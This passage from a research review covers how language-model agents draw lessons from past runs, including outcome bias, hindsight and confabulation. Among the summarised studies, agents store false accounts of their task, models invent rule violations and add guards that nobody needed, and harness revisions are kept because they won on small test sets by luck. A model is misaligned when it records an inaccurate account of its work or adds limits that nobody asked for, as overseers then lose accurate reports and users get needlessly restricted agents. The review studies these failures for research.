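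Schubert and colleagues also trained artificial agents specifically to do well on slot-machine games, and these agents developed the same asymmetries, so the asymmetries may be a reasonable way to earn rewards. They could still produce inaccurate lessons, because a writer with the same asymmetries would overstate how well the agent's past decisions had worked.

A related weakness appears when the correct rule changes. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a card-sorting task in which the player infers from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule later switches. Every model except DeepSeek made more errors from sticking to an old rule than errors of other kinds, while people did the opposite. An agent with this tendency would be slow to give up a lesson about a website that has since changed,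 even after clear failures.

### Prior knowledge and irrelevant text

Models also bring their own assumptions about how causes work. Suppose that a slow page and a missing permission can each make a download fail. If the download failed and the page was slow, a missing permission becomes less likely, because the failure already has an explanation. Psychologists call this explaining away. If nobody knows yet whether the download failed, learning that the page was slow should not change how likely a missing permission seems. People often explain away too little in the first situation and treat one cause as evidence for the other in the second.

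*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on 11 questions of this kind, set in stories about the weather, the economy and society. Most of the models were less prone to both mistakes than the students. When the effect had occurred, the students rated one cause only about 10 percentage points less likely when the other cause was present than when it was absent. The difference was much larger for most models.

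The models also relied more heavily on the causes named in the prompt. Dettki and colleagues measured this with a formula in which each cause has its own chance of producing the effect. If both causes are present,

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. If a cause is absent, its term drops out. With b at 0.1 and one cause of strength 0.8, the effect has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.2, or 82%. Subtracting b from the average strength of the causes gives a score for reliance on the stated causes, here 0.7 if both have the same strength. Most models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the maximum of 1. It treated the listed causes as nearly certain to work and left almost no room for others.

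Assuming that the listed causes are the only ones is sensible in a puzzle, and the prompts didn't say whether to consider others. The same assumption could be a mistake when interpreting an agent's run. The invoice agent's record includes a missing button and perhaps a slow page, but not the supplier's billing schedule. A writer that treats the recorded causes as a complete list will be too confident about one of them.

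To reduce the role of prior knowledge, Dettki and colleagues replaced meaningful names, such as "interest rates", with random strings of letters and digits. In other versions they inserted irrelevant sentences, and both changes affected many models. Irrelevant text often weakened explaining away and led models to treat independent causes as related, although step-by-step reasoning largely restored the original pattern of explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements hardly changed under any of these conditions. Irrelevant text matters for agents because most of the text in a long run has no bearing on the outcome, but this evidence suggests that stronger models are fairly robust to it.

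In the medicine task, the three models rated unnamed or invented treatments no lower than familiar ones, and if anything slightly higher. Their knowledge of real drugs therefore can't be the main reason the ratings were so high.

### What happened and what could have happened

A lesson from a failure should usually identify something the agent could have done differently. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues tested whether models consider such alternatives when they assign blame. In their test, two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant's force is their strength multiplied by the percentage of their full effort they make, and they succeed if their combined force at least equals the box's weight. In one case, the box weighs 5 and both contestants have strength 5. One makes 20% effort and the other 60%, so they exert forces of 1 and 3, and the lift fails.

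Observers can assign blame differently depending on whether they judge force or effort. A contestant of strength 3 at full effort and a contestant of strength 10 at 30% effort both exert a force of 3. An observer who judges by force would blame them equally, but one who considers how much more each could have done would blame the stronger contestant.

Xiang and colleagues compared the answers of ten models with several simple rules. A rule based on force alone best fit the answers of most models, including all four Llama models. People's answers fit a combination of how hard the contestants had tried and how much harder they could have tried. The models differed from people mainly when the lift failed. When it succeeded, even small models gave credit much as people did. Larger models came closer to people's judgements of failure, but force still best explained most of these models' answers.

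A plausible reason is that the prompt stated each contestant's force, while working out an alternative takes a short calculation, and the models had to answer with a number from 0 to 10. Blame is also partly a moral judgement, so a model that disagrees with people about blame might still agree with them about what caused the failure. Even so, the result is a reason to check whether an agent's lesson from a failed run considers what else the agent could have done or only blames the most visible shortfall.

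*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) offers some related evidence. The researchers asked 32 models how much responsibility or blame people in short stories deserved, on a four-step scale from "no" to "high". The best model, Grok 4.3, gave the same answer as two psychology experts 58% of the time. The researchers then examined five small open models using probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict a fact about the story from the numbers inside the model. In the three largest, probes could tell whether a character had acted on purpose, or had a duty to prevent the harm, with close to 90% accuracy (chance is 50%).

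A model may hold such information without using it, so the researchers also shifted the model's internal numbers in the direction the probe had found. If the model uses the information, its judgement should change as attribution theory predicts. For intention and duty, this happened in all five models when the researchers intervened at the right depth. It happened least for controllability, or whether the character could in practice have prevented the outcome. Controllability matters most for a useful lesson, and this result is consistent with the weak use of alternatives in the box-lifting study. But the largest model they probed had only 8 billion parameters, and a failed intervention may mean only that the probe found the wrong direction.

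### News on the right subject

The experiments so far give the model a short list of possible causes. A model explaining a real event has to choose from messier evidence, and it may pick whatever shares the event's subject. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, which uses prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. They showed a model a price change and recent news articles, and asked how likely each article was to have caused the change. The model could also answer that none had. This task resembles reflection because the model knows the outcome and has to work backwards to the cause.

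The model's answer was sometimes convincing, as when it gave a score of 0.95 to an article reporting that the Bank of Japan was considering an interest rate increase. After the article appeared, the estimated chance that the bank would raise rates by 21 to 40 hundredths of a percentage point rose from 69% to 84%. In another case, the chance that the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000 fell from 32% to 22.5% and then recovered, and the model gave a score of 0.75 to an article reporting that Ethereum's price was flat. It often chose the same article for other Ethereum contracts, whether their prices had risen or fallen.

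This mistake is easy to spot with Kelley's covariation principle, because an article that appears with both rises and falls explains neither. Someone looking at one contract at a time would miss this, because the article is recent and on the right subject. An agent's writer could make the same error by blaming every failed download on the one warning message that mentions downloads, even though successful runs contain the message too.

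The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often the error occurs. Other results suggest that the rate depends on the model. Qwen3-32B attributed 47.8% of price moves to news, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B attributed 11.9%. No answer key exists, so the larger model may have missed some real causes. But for moves with an apparent news cause, a forecasting system trained on the larger model's explanations made better predictions than one trained on the smaller model's (a correlation of 0.525 against 0.357 on the exchange Kalshi). A large Qwen model had decided which moves belonged in that group, which may have favoured the larger model's explanations. Across all moves, the system trained on the smaller model's explanations made better predictions.

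### Direct tests of Kelley's three cues

No published study appears to have varied consensus, distinctiveness and consistency independently and measured how each affects a language model's causal judgements. McArthur found that students used consistency the most and consensus the least, but there seems to be no comparable finding for models.

The closest study, *Talent or Luck?* (2025), asks models to choose between internal and external explanations for what happens to people with different social identities. In one comparison between two characters, Aya-Expanse-8B and Llama-3.3-70B leaned towards external causes and Qwen-32B towards internal ones. Typically, 88% to 97% of choices stayed the same after a small change in wording. This is evidence that models can have different default explanations, but it doesn't show what they would choose if told that everyone else had failed too.

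An easy, direct test would put McArthur's eight patterns of facts into short prompts about a failed download and ask a model whether to blame the agent, the site or the circumstances. Until someone runs this test, it is unclear whether adding other agents' results to a memory bank would change the lessons a writer draws from it.

### Models that choose their own tests

Agents can also gather evidence by trying things. Psychologists study this with the blicket detector, a machine that switches on when someone places certain objects, called blickets, on it. One blicket is enough under an "or" rule, but an "and" rule requires two together, just as a download may need both a loaded page and a valid login.

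The rule affects which tests are informative. Suppose two of four objects are blickets. Trying them one at a time identifies both under an "or" rule but reveals very little under an "and" rule, because the machine never switches on. Under "and", it works better to start with all four and remove one at a time, putting each back before removing the next, since the machine then goes off only when a blicket is missing. Under "or", the machine would stay on throughout, because at least one blicket would always be there.

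Adults find "and" rules harder than "or" rules, but young children apparently don't when they have enough evidence. In an online version of the task described in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children took about 12.4 actions on average under either rule. Language models seem to resemble the adults. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which language agents reliably found "or" rules but failed on "and" rules.

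Richards, Gopnik and Precup (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let adults choose their own tests. These adults did much better at "and" rules than those in many earlier studies, who had only watched someone else's demonstrations. They still needed more tests for "and" rules than for "or" rules. Some of the strongest language models came close to human accuracy on the same task, but they often chose less efficient tests and had a similar gap between the two rules. Extra tests matter for agents because each one can take time and money, and some, such as submitting a payment twice, may do harm.

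One way to waste tests is to try only things that fit the current guess. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures this tendency on a blicket task in which a model alternates for 45 turns between stating a guess and testing a set of objects. It compares the number of tests that are incompatible with the model's guess to the number that are compatible. An invoice agent that suspects a slow page might wait and click the March button again, which fits its guess but may only produce the same error. Clicking the February button immediately would be more informative. If that download works, the page has already loaded and the problem is probably specific to March.

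## Lessons written from chance outcomes

Even a well-chosen test can mislead an agent, because outcomes depend partly on luck. A poor tool often works, for example, and even a reliable one occasionally fails. A model writing a lesson may judge the agent's decision by such an outcome and write a rule based on luck. Psychologists have studied this mistake in people since the 1970s, and *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how much it affects the lessons that models write and read.

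### Judging a decision by its outcome

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a set of similar decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The doctor had the same information in both versions, and the students knew all of it.

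Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias, which means letting the outcome affect one's judgement of a decision despite already knowing everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Seven of the eight students they questioned afterwards said outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too. In a later experiment, students predicted how competent each doctor would be in future. They scored doctors about 3 points lower out of 100 after bad outcomes, even though the instructions said other staff performed the procedures.

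Baron and Hershey repeated the test with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, because the students might not have believed they had all the facts. When a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200, participants rated his decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the original medical experiment with 692 people online and found the bias again.

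It is often reasonable to learn from outcomes. Baron and Hershey give the example of drawing cards from a deck. Each draw provides some information about the proportion of red cards if nobody knows it, but none if the deck is an ordinary one and the player puts each card back. An agent that has used a tool twice is closer to the first situation, and one that has used it hundreds of times is closer to the second. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the related point that outcomes measure the quality of language models' decisions only under strong assumptions.

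Hindsight bias is a different error, in which knowing an outcome makes it seem to have been more likely all along. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975), students read about a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. In all 24 comparisons like this, students gave an outcome a higher chance if they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Most of the reports were false, so the students weren't just remembering history.

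In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but the average increase was still 9.2 points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after "sharp reverses". A writer that knows a run failed could likewise pick whichever detail best fits the failure. Nakayashiki cites research in which language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people when judging legal responsibility.

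### A reliable tool fails once

In a sample case from Nakayashiki's paper, an agent has to export the night's sales records and can use either of two tools. In the log, one tool succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. They cost the same, and someone has to repeat a failed run by hand. Last time, the agent used the better tool and got a message that the service was temporarily unavailable. It now has to choose which tool to call first.

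The extra failure changes the better tool's record from 202 of 240, or 84.2%, to 202 of 241, or 83.8%. The other tool's success rate is 60.4%, so the agent should keep using the better one. The better tool fails about once in six runs, and it would take 95 failures in a row to bring its success rate below the other tool's. According to the log, failures are independent, one-off events. Following a lesson such as "switch tools" would therefore raise the chance of failure on the next run from about 16% to about 40%.

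Nakayashiki generated 256 imaginary tasks of this kind. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its recorded runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. The gap was always large enough that one more result could not change which tool had the better record. Each task came with four scripted versions of the previous run, one for each combination of tool (better or worse) and outcome (success or failure). Nakayashiki assigned the outcomes, so they did not depend on whether the agent had chosen well.

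A model read one of these runs and wrote a lesson, following ReasoningBank's instructions, slightly adapted to the tasks. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. It saw the log, the previous result and one memory item. The item was either the lesson from that run, a lesson from the version of that run with the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare order to use the worse tool.

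In most agents, a lesson may be the only trace of an earlier run. Here the reader had the whole record, so the lesson from the previous run added no observation about either tool. A reader that knew this would have had no reason to let the lesson change its choice. But the reader could tell from the prompt only that the memory came from earlier runs of the task, so it might reasonably have thought the memory reflected wider experience.

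Readers might also change tools simply because they know about the failure, with or without a lesson. To separate the two influences, Nakayashiki compared how much the outcome mattered with the lesson and with the irrelevant fact:

effect = (F₁ − S₁) − (F₀ − S₀)

F is the share of readers that chose the worse tool after the better one failed, and S is the share that chose the worse tool after the better one succeeded. The subscript is 1 for readers with the lesson and 0 for readers with the irrelevant fact.

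### What the readers chose

When the better tool failed by chance, readers given the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. The rate was 0.4% for readers given either an irrelevant fact or a lesson from a successful run instead. When the better tool succeeded, the rate was 0.1% with either the lesson from that success or an irrelevant fact. The effect was therefore (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1), or 11.2 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 12.6).

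This is strong evidence that the lessons changed the choices in this setting. Nakayashiki published the plan, tasks and analysis code before the main experiment, then ran it once on eleven models and obtained 90,084 usable answers. That left little room to choose a convenient analysis afterwards, although pilot runs had influenced the design.

In the sample case, the worse tool fails about 24 percentage points more often, so switching to it 11.2% of the time would cause a modest average increase in failures, fewer than three per 100 runs that follow a chance failure.

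The effect was 0.042 in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent, and 0.181 in the other half. The smaller effect clearly reflects an error, because the reader had been told that the last failure did not matter. Nakayashiki is more cautious about calling the larger effect an error, since a recent failure could mean that a tool has broken.

By a rough calculation for the sample case without its statement about independence, switching makes sense only if the initial chance that the better tool had broken was about 6% or more. The calculation assumes that a broken tool always fails and will still be broken next time. Seeing the tool fail raises a 6% chance to about 29%, because working tools fail much less often. The expected success rate on the next run is then 0.71 × 84.2%, or about 60%, which is almost exactly the other tool's rate. An initial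 chance of 6% seems high, given that the prompts described the log as stable for months and both tools as operational that day. Readers with the irrelevant fact also almost always stayed with the better tool. So most of the switching was probably a mistake in these tasks too, but a less obvious one.

Six of the eleven models met Nakayashiki's criteria for being affected: Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Large 4, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7. Qwen chose the worse tool after a chance failure in 39.1% of cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects that did not meet the criteria. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in any of the four conditions that define the measure. Each model read only its own lessons, so the results don't show whether these three wrote better lessons, read bad ones more sensibly, or both.

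### Lucky successes

Research summarised by Lewis and Simmons (2020) shows that people have outcome bias in both directions, judging wise decisions badly when they turn out badly and unwise decisions well when they turn out well. In Nakayashiki's experiment, only bad luck had much effect. When the previous run had succeeded by chance with the worse tool, readers chose that tool again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson from that success and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact, a measured effect of 0.002. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to an exception, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 cases with the lesson and none without it.

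This result is surprising given the slot-machine experiments of Schubert and colleagues, in which Claude 1.3 learned more from its wins than from its losses. Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's separate instructions for failures may be responsible, because they are written on the assumption that something was wrong with the run. The scripts could also have contributed, because the agent gave a reason for its choice only when it chose the better tool.

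The comparison with people is loose because Baron and Hershey's students rated decisions, while the models only chose a tool. A model could have judged a lucky decision more favorably and still declined to repeat it after seeing the log.

### A bad lesson or a bad reading

Some of the lessons treated the failure as chance, which was consistent with the log. Claude Opus 5.5, writing about a shipping tool that had succeeded in 210 of 240 runs, called the failure "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended staying with the tool. The lesson's reader stayed with it.

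Writing about a failed backup, Qwen 3.8 Max advised the reader to "try the alternate backup tool in the same run before calling finish". This is sensible advice for an agent still working on the task after a failure. The reader was starting a new run, in which nothing had failed yet, and it chose the worse tool first, explaining that "the stored guidance says to fall back". When given the irrelevant fact, the same model chose the better tool and cited that tool's record of 309 successes in 365 runs.

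Grok 4.7's lesson from a failed software build also included advice to switch tools after an error, but added a more general claim: "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check". This was bad advice for the task, because the log showed that the success rates were stable and the failures independent. Again, the reader with the lesson chose the worse tool, while the reader with the irrelevant fact chose the better one.

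A chance failure can therefore affect the next decision because the writer gives bad advice or because the reader applies a reasonable recovery step where it doesn't belong. Qwen's case looks mostly like a misreading, while Grok's involves both problems. Nakayashiki selected the examples by fixed rules, but the examples don't show how common each problem is.

The main results can't separate the two explanations either, because they record only each reader's final choice of tool. When the better tool had succeeded in the preceding run, readers who saw a lesson written after a failure almost never chose the worse tool (0.2% of cases). General advice against the better tool should still have influenced some of them, whereas advice to switch after an error would not have applied. The low rate fits the misreading explanation, but the recent success could also have led readers to ignore bad advice.

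The experiment also does not show that the advice itself was responsible. Every lesson from a failure also reminded the reader that the tool had failed, and that reminder alone might have had the same effect. Nakayashiki proposes testing this with a memory item that states the failure as a plain fact. To help test the misreading explanation, a lesson could say explicitly that its recovery step applies only within the run where the error occurred.

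Simple checks of a lesson's wording would not have predicted which models were misled. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its lessons from these failures but was never misled, while Grok never named it and was misled. A model's response to a bare order to use the worse tool on every run did not reliably predict this either. The order strongly influenced Gemini, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek, but Kimi K3 disobeyed it in all 1,024 cases and Grok in all but four. Both still followed their own misleading lessons more than 10% of the time. A developer who tested these two models only with planted orders would have wrongly concluded that they were safe from bad memories.

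### Changing the writer's instructions

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the writer's instructions. One added a three-sentence note telling the writer to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The other replaced the separate success and failure instructions with a single version, which also asked the writer to say if nothing needed to change. With either change, the writer could still see the outcome.

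The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

| Model | Original instructions | With the note | Single version | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
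| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Both changes helped on average, but neither worked for every model. The note clearly helped three of the six affected models, and the single version helped all but Mistral. It isn't clear why the single version worked, because it both removed the special instructions for failures and let the writer recommend no change.

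The note resembles Fischhoff's instruction to some students to ignore the outcome, which made little difference. But in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants first judged an event's likelihood in hindsight, then had to judge it as if in foresight, and their average estimate fell from 58.9% to 49.2%. So the note's limited success with some models does not mean that such instructions are useless.

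The changes could also stop agents from learning useful lessons. Every failure in the experiment was temporary, so a writer that ignored all failures would have done perfectly. If a supplier had permanently shut down the better tool, a writer that treated the first error as bad luck might store nothing, and the agent would call the tool again. By the calculation above, the agent should switch after a second failure even if the initial chance of a breakdown was only about 1%. A good instruction would have to produce different lessons for temporary and permanent faults, and Nakayashiki did not test whether these instructions do.

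The results also may not apply to working agents for other reasons. The tasks were artificial, and the reader saw one lesson once and named a tool without running it. Most real agents don't have a reliable log of hundreds of runs to check a lesson against. Without one, a misleading lesson might have more influence, but a single failure would also be better evidence. Nakayashiki is the paper's only author, and nobody has repeated the experiment. A separate analysis of the same records reproduced the main figures, so a calculation error is unlikely. But the size of the effect could easily differ with other tasks or instructions.

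### Revisions that win by luck

Luck can also mislead an agent that compares several runs before it changes anything. In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent that controls a simulated robot arm through a screen. A second agent reads the coding agent's runs, looks for a general cause of failure and revises the harness (the prompts, tools and control rules around the model). A revision works like a lesson because it turns an explanation of past runs into a change in later ones.

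The system tests each revision on a fixed set of tasks and keeps it only if it succeeds more often than the current version. With five test runs, one lucky success raises the score by 20 percentage points. As Wei and colleagues point out, a revision can then beat the current version "purely by luck", and later revisions build on it.

Researchers ran the process for 30 rounds with four different numbers of test runs, then tried each final version on tasks not used in those rounds. The original harness succeeded on 51% of them.

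| Test runs per round | Revisions kept | Score on the test runs, before and after | Final score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20% → 40% | 47% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% → 70% | 54% |
| 20 | 2 | 40% → 55% | 51% |
| 100 | 8 | 41% → 60% | 67% |

With five test runs, the test score doubled but performance on new tasks fell slightly. With ten, the system reached the highest test score but gained only three points on new tasks. Wei and colleagues found a clear improvement only with 100 test runs.

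More test runs don't make lucky wins rarer, but they do make them smaller. Suppose that every run has a 40% chance of success and a revision changes nothing. The revision will still beat the old version about 37% of the time with five runs each, and about 47% of the time with 100, because ties are less common. The average lucky lead, however, falls from about 32 percentage points to about 6. Smaller lucky leads do less damage, because a much worse revision can rarely win and a later, better one can easily overtake the winner. With five runs, one lucky score can set a standard that good revisions rarely beat. This may partly explain why the system rejected all 27 revisions after the one it kept in round 3.

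Keeping every revision was worse. With 100 test runs, the success rate rose from 42% to 47% by the fifth round and then fell to 34% by the eighth. It also fell with the smaller sets, although with five runs the drop from 40% to zero was a change from only two successes to none.

The comparison between versions was therefore useful but not very precise. Wei and colleagues tried 20 revised versions on new tasks. Those the system had kept averaged 54.0%, and those it had rejected averaged 50.9%. The researchers ran the process only once for each number of test runs, so luck may also account for part of the differences in the table.

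## Explanations of failure that the run does not support

A good decision can fail by chance, and then there may be nothing to learn from the run. Most failed runs contain mistakes, but the model writing the lesson often has to find them with only the word "fail" as guidance. It can then describe a task the agent was never given, or explain a failure that did not happen.

### One label for many faults

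Outcome-only feedback shows whether a run passed or failed, but not which step went wrong. The invoice agent would get the same "fail" whether it had clicked too early or the invoice did not exist yet. A pass-or-fail label carries at most one bit of information, enough to decide between two equally likely explanations. Picking out the faulty step from 32 equally likely ones takes five bits. The writer has to get the rest from the text of the run or from its own assumptions.

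The text of a failed run can mislead readers about what went wrong. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs by agents that fixed software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, which should reduce outcome bias. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so the end of the run gave no sign of the problem.

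Mistakes also came in clusters. In terminal tasks, the next step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. Rahman and colleagues take this to mean that one error leads to another, although hard tasks would also produce strings of errors. Rejected commands and other faulty actions were the most common mistakes, but the models that classified them judged that most were caused by something earlier. An agent that blames the most conspicuous error will therefore often miss what caused it.

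In about 43% of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually rather than happening at a single step. A writer who has to give one reason for such a failure cannot give a correct one.

Sometimes the fault lies outside the agent, as when a test rejects a correct program. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that separates such task defects from the agent's errors. The people who classified the failures agreed with each other at 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance, and the best automated judge agreed with people at about 0.83. That judge could run code and tests, so it did not have to rely on the text of the run.

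### A mug remembered as a tomato

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked at what Reflexion agents write when they keep failing. They used old logs of GPT-3.5 attempting 134 household tasks in ALFWorld up to 15 times each. In 50 of the tasks, the agent failed at least once and wrote a reflection. To find agents that had stopped learning anything new, the researchers defined a reflection repetition rate:

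RRR = (reflections that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all reflections − 1)

The formula subtracts one from the number of reflections because the first has no earlier one to copy. Two reflections count as near copies if a standard text-comparison program scores their similarity at 0.85 or more out of 1. If an agent writes five reflections and three of them nearly copy earlier ones, its RRR is 3/(5 − 1), or 0.75. Dixit and colleagues called a memory "frozen" if its RRR was at least 0.5, as it was in 16 of the 50 tasks.

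None of the agent's 121 reflections on those 16 tasks mentioned the object it was supposed to handle. In one task, it had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections on this task referred to a tomato and a microwave, even though the game showed the correct task at the start of every attempt. Dixit and colleagues call it memory confabulation when an agent stores a false account of its task and keeps acting on it.

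The frozen tasks took an average of 7.6 trials to solve, compared with 1.5 for the others, and the correlation between RRR and the number of trials was 0.81. Some of this correlation is built into the measure. A task solved after one reflection cannot show repetition, and each further failure adds a reflection that has more earlier ones to resemble. Repetition also does not always indicate error, because an agent may repeat a correct diagnosis it cannot act on.

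### Did the false memories cause the failures?

Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks, wiping the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks in one trial each, compared with seven and eight trials in the old logs, and did not solve the other 14 within its limit of ten trials. The researchers conclude that memory had directly harmed the agent on the first two tasks, and that it lacked the ability to do the rest.

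Even the two successes are doubtful evidence of harm. If "one trial" means the first attempt, an ordinary Reflexion agent would also have had an empty memory, so wiping the memory cannot explain the successes. Luck or a change in the model since the original runs could explain them. Tasks chosen because they once took many attempts will also tend to take fewer the second time.

The figures for the other 14 tasks are hard to reconcile. The paper's main table lists how many trials each task took in the original logs, and ten of these 14 took between two and nine. Taken literally, this means the agent solved those ten tasks with its faulty memories and failed them without any memories. But the same table counts none of the 16 tasks as solved in the original runs.

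Dixit and colleagues also tried to improve the reflections. A small program searched each run for actions that got the response "Nothing happens" and for actions repeated in a loop. It listed them in the reflection prompt, so the model did not have to find the failed steps itself. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86% (134 of 156), and the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than without memory.

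However, the new prompt also restated the task and told the model to name the exact objects, which could account for much of the rise to 86%. The 0% comes from the old logs, so a fair comparison would need a fresh run with the old prompt. That run would also help rule out a mismatch between the numbering of the game files and the logs, which could also explain the 0%. Dixit and colleagues took the correct object from the name of each task's game file, so a mismatch would make reflections on the right task appear to describe a different one.

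The newer GPT-4o-mini, using ordinary Reflexion, did not make the same mistake and named the right object in all 142 of its reflections. It still solved only two of the 16 tasks, and its average RRR was 0.53. Reflections can therefore describe the task correctly but still be repetitive and of little use.

The paper also claims more broadly that outcome-only feedback causes frozen memories. It reports frozen rates of 32% for ALFWorld, 82% for an online shopping task and 46% for the HotpotQA questions, compared with 17% for programming problems, where unit tests identify the case that failed. The HotpotQA figures appear to measure something other than frozen memories, because "frozen" there means that the agent never answered the question correctly in seven attempts, and the average "RRR" of 0.059 is the rate at which it corrected wrong answers. The other three sets of tasks differ in many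 ways besides their feedback, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The researchers also gave the writer the exact failing test on four frozen programming problems. The agent solved two of the four both before and after the change, but after it the agent solved one new problem and failed one it had solved before. The average RRR fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems at the first attempt and wrote no reflections on them, so their RRR counted as zero. On the other two problems, the RRR rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.

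Extracting failed steps with a program is still sensible, because the writer then starts from something the environment returned. This gives the writer a better description of the failure, but the writer still has to infer the cause. The response "Nothing happens" can mean that the agent is in the wrong place, has the wrong object or has phrased the command badly. A similar gap appeared in the shopping task, where 121 of 218 reflections in frozen memories described an error, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying which size, colour or price requirement the item failed to meet. Dixit and colleagues count these as confabulation too, although an accurate but incomplete note should do far less damage than a false one.

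### A fix for a violation that never happened

In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what a model does when there is no failure to explain. The model read records of a simple board game and could add any of four components to the harness of the agent that played it. One component was a guard against a "special-rule violation". The only such violation in the game's program was an illegal castling move, which the program that generated ordinary moves could not produce. In most conditions, each of the five models did 12 runs.

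| What the model saw | Runs in which it added the guard |
|---|---|
| A real illegal move | 60 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, with no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, with a repeated square in some games | 15 of 60 |
| The same, plus a statement that the rules were complete | 0 of 60 |
| The same, without the claim that the games had failed | 0 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, with other patterns, such as a shared column | 0 of 180 |

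In the 15 runs, the models justified the guard by citing violations such as repeated moves to the same position, although the records marked every move as legal. The models invented violations only when the pattern resembled a rule from a familiar game (chess, for example, has a rule about repeated positions), the prompt left open whether other rules existed, and the instructions assumed that there had been failures. Removing any one of these conditions reduced the number of invented violations to zero.

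The error is partly understandable, because the instructions falsely described the games as failing, and a model that believed this had some reason to suspect an unstated rule. But it could also have added nothing, as happened in 43 of the 60 runs. An agent's writer faces the same conflict whenever a judge wrongly labels a successful run a failure.

GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, in only 12 runs. The other four models accounted for four cases in 48 runs, compared with none in 48 when there was no pattern. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time. Wang and colleagues later tested three more models and found two cases in 36 runs. The experiment shows that a current model can invent a failure and that one sentence in the prompt can stop it, but it gives little reason to think that most models would invent one.

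Wording the instructions so that they did not presuppose failures also worked less reliably over several rounds. Wang and colleagues used such instructions in four rounds in which the models could add components but never remove them. By the last round, the guard was present in 11 of 60 cases. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each added it in five, although in the single-round tests DeepSeek-V4-Flash had added it only when there was a real illegal move. Repeatedly asking for improvements may itself imply that something needs fixing. The guard blocked no legal moves and so did not lower the score, which means that judging changes by score alone gave no reason to reject it.

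### Finding the step that went wrong

A useful explanation of a real failure usually has to identify where the failure began. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gives a common definition. A step contains a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action would have made the run succeed, provided that all earlier steps stayed the same and everything afterwards went right. The critical step is the earliest one with a decisive error. Suppose the invoice agent opens last year's invoices, finds nothing for March and reports that the invoice is missing. The report is wrong, but the critical step is opening the wrong year's invoices.

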